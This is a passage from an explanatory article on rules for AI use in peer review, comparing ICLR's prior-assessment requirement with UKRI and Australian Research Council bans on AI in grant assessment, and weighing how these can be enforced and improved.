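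The rule gives organisers two texts to compare, which a detector can't, but it doesn't establish whether a reviewer wrote her assessment before consulting an AI. She could ask a chatbot for its verdict, write a few sentences of her own that agree with it, and submit those as her original assessment, and the two texts would still match.

The penalty for mismatches could also discourage good revisions. If a model points out a real error in a proof, the reviewer should lower her score, but doing so creates the kind of mismatch the organisers look for. ICLR could reduce this risk by treating explained changes differently from unexplained ones. The rule also gives reviewers a reason to hide their AI use, because only those who admit to it have to submit the extra material.

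Requiring every reviewer to submit a short assessment, which the software locks before the full review is due, would remove that incentive. It would also record when each reviewer first made a judgement, although a reviewer could still consult a chatbot before writing the assessment. If each assessment took five minutes, a conference with 75,800 reviews would take reviewers about 6,300 extra hours.

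### Funders' bans

Grant funders mostly forbid AI assessment outright. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows assessors to use generative AI only to refine their language. They may not enter any part of an application into a tool, or use one to understand, summarise or evaluate the content. The Australian Research Council adopted a similar rule on 28 April 2026, in line with Australia's main medical research funder. Its assessors may use AI only to improve the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of assessments they have drafted.

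The two rules permit almost the same thing, but the Australian wording is slightly closer to a judgement-first workflow because it is written for assessors who already have a draft. UKRI's policy covers confidentiality and penalties in more detail. If UKRI upholds an allegation of misconduct, it can reject the assessor's own applications, bar the assessor from applying or reviewing, and recover unspent grant money.

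Both funders face the enforcement problem that Saha and colleagues describe, since a detector that flags 3% of permitted reviews can't justify penalties like these. ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could check all of them for AI text, but funders generally keep theirs confidential. A ban probably still deters many assessors, particularly those who apply to the same funder, but neither funder can assume that every assessor works without seeing an AI score.

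Funders could also reduce the temptation to consult a chatbot. ICLR's reviewers had two weeks to review five papers each, according to Plagiarism Today, and some may have turned to AI because they ran out of time. Smaller workloads would help. Showing assessors a secure official AI assessment after they have locked their own marks might also help, because they would have less reason to get one elsewhere. A funder could test this by offering the official assessment to a random half of its assessors and asking all of them, anonymously, whether they had consulted a chatbot.
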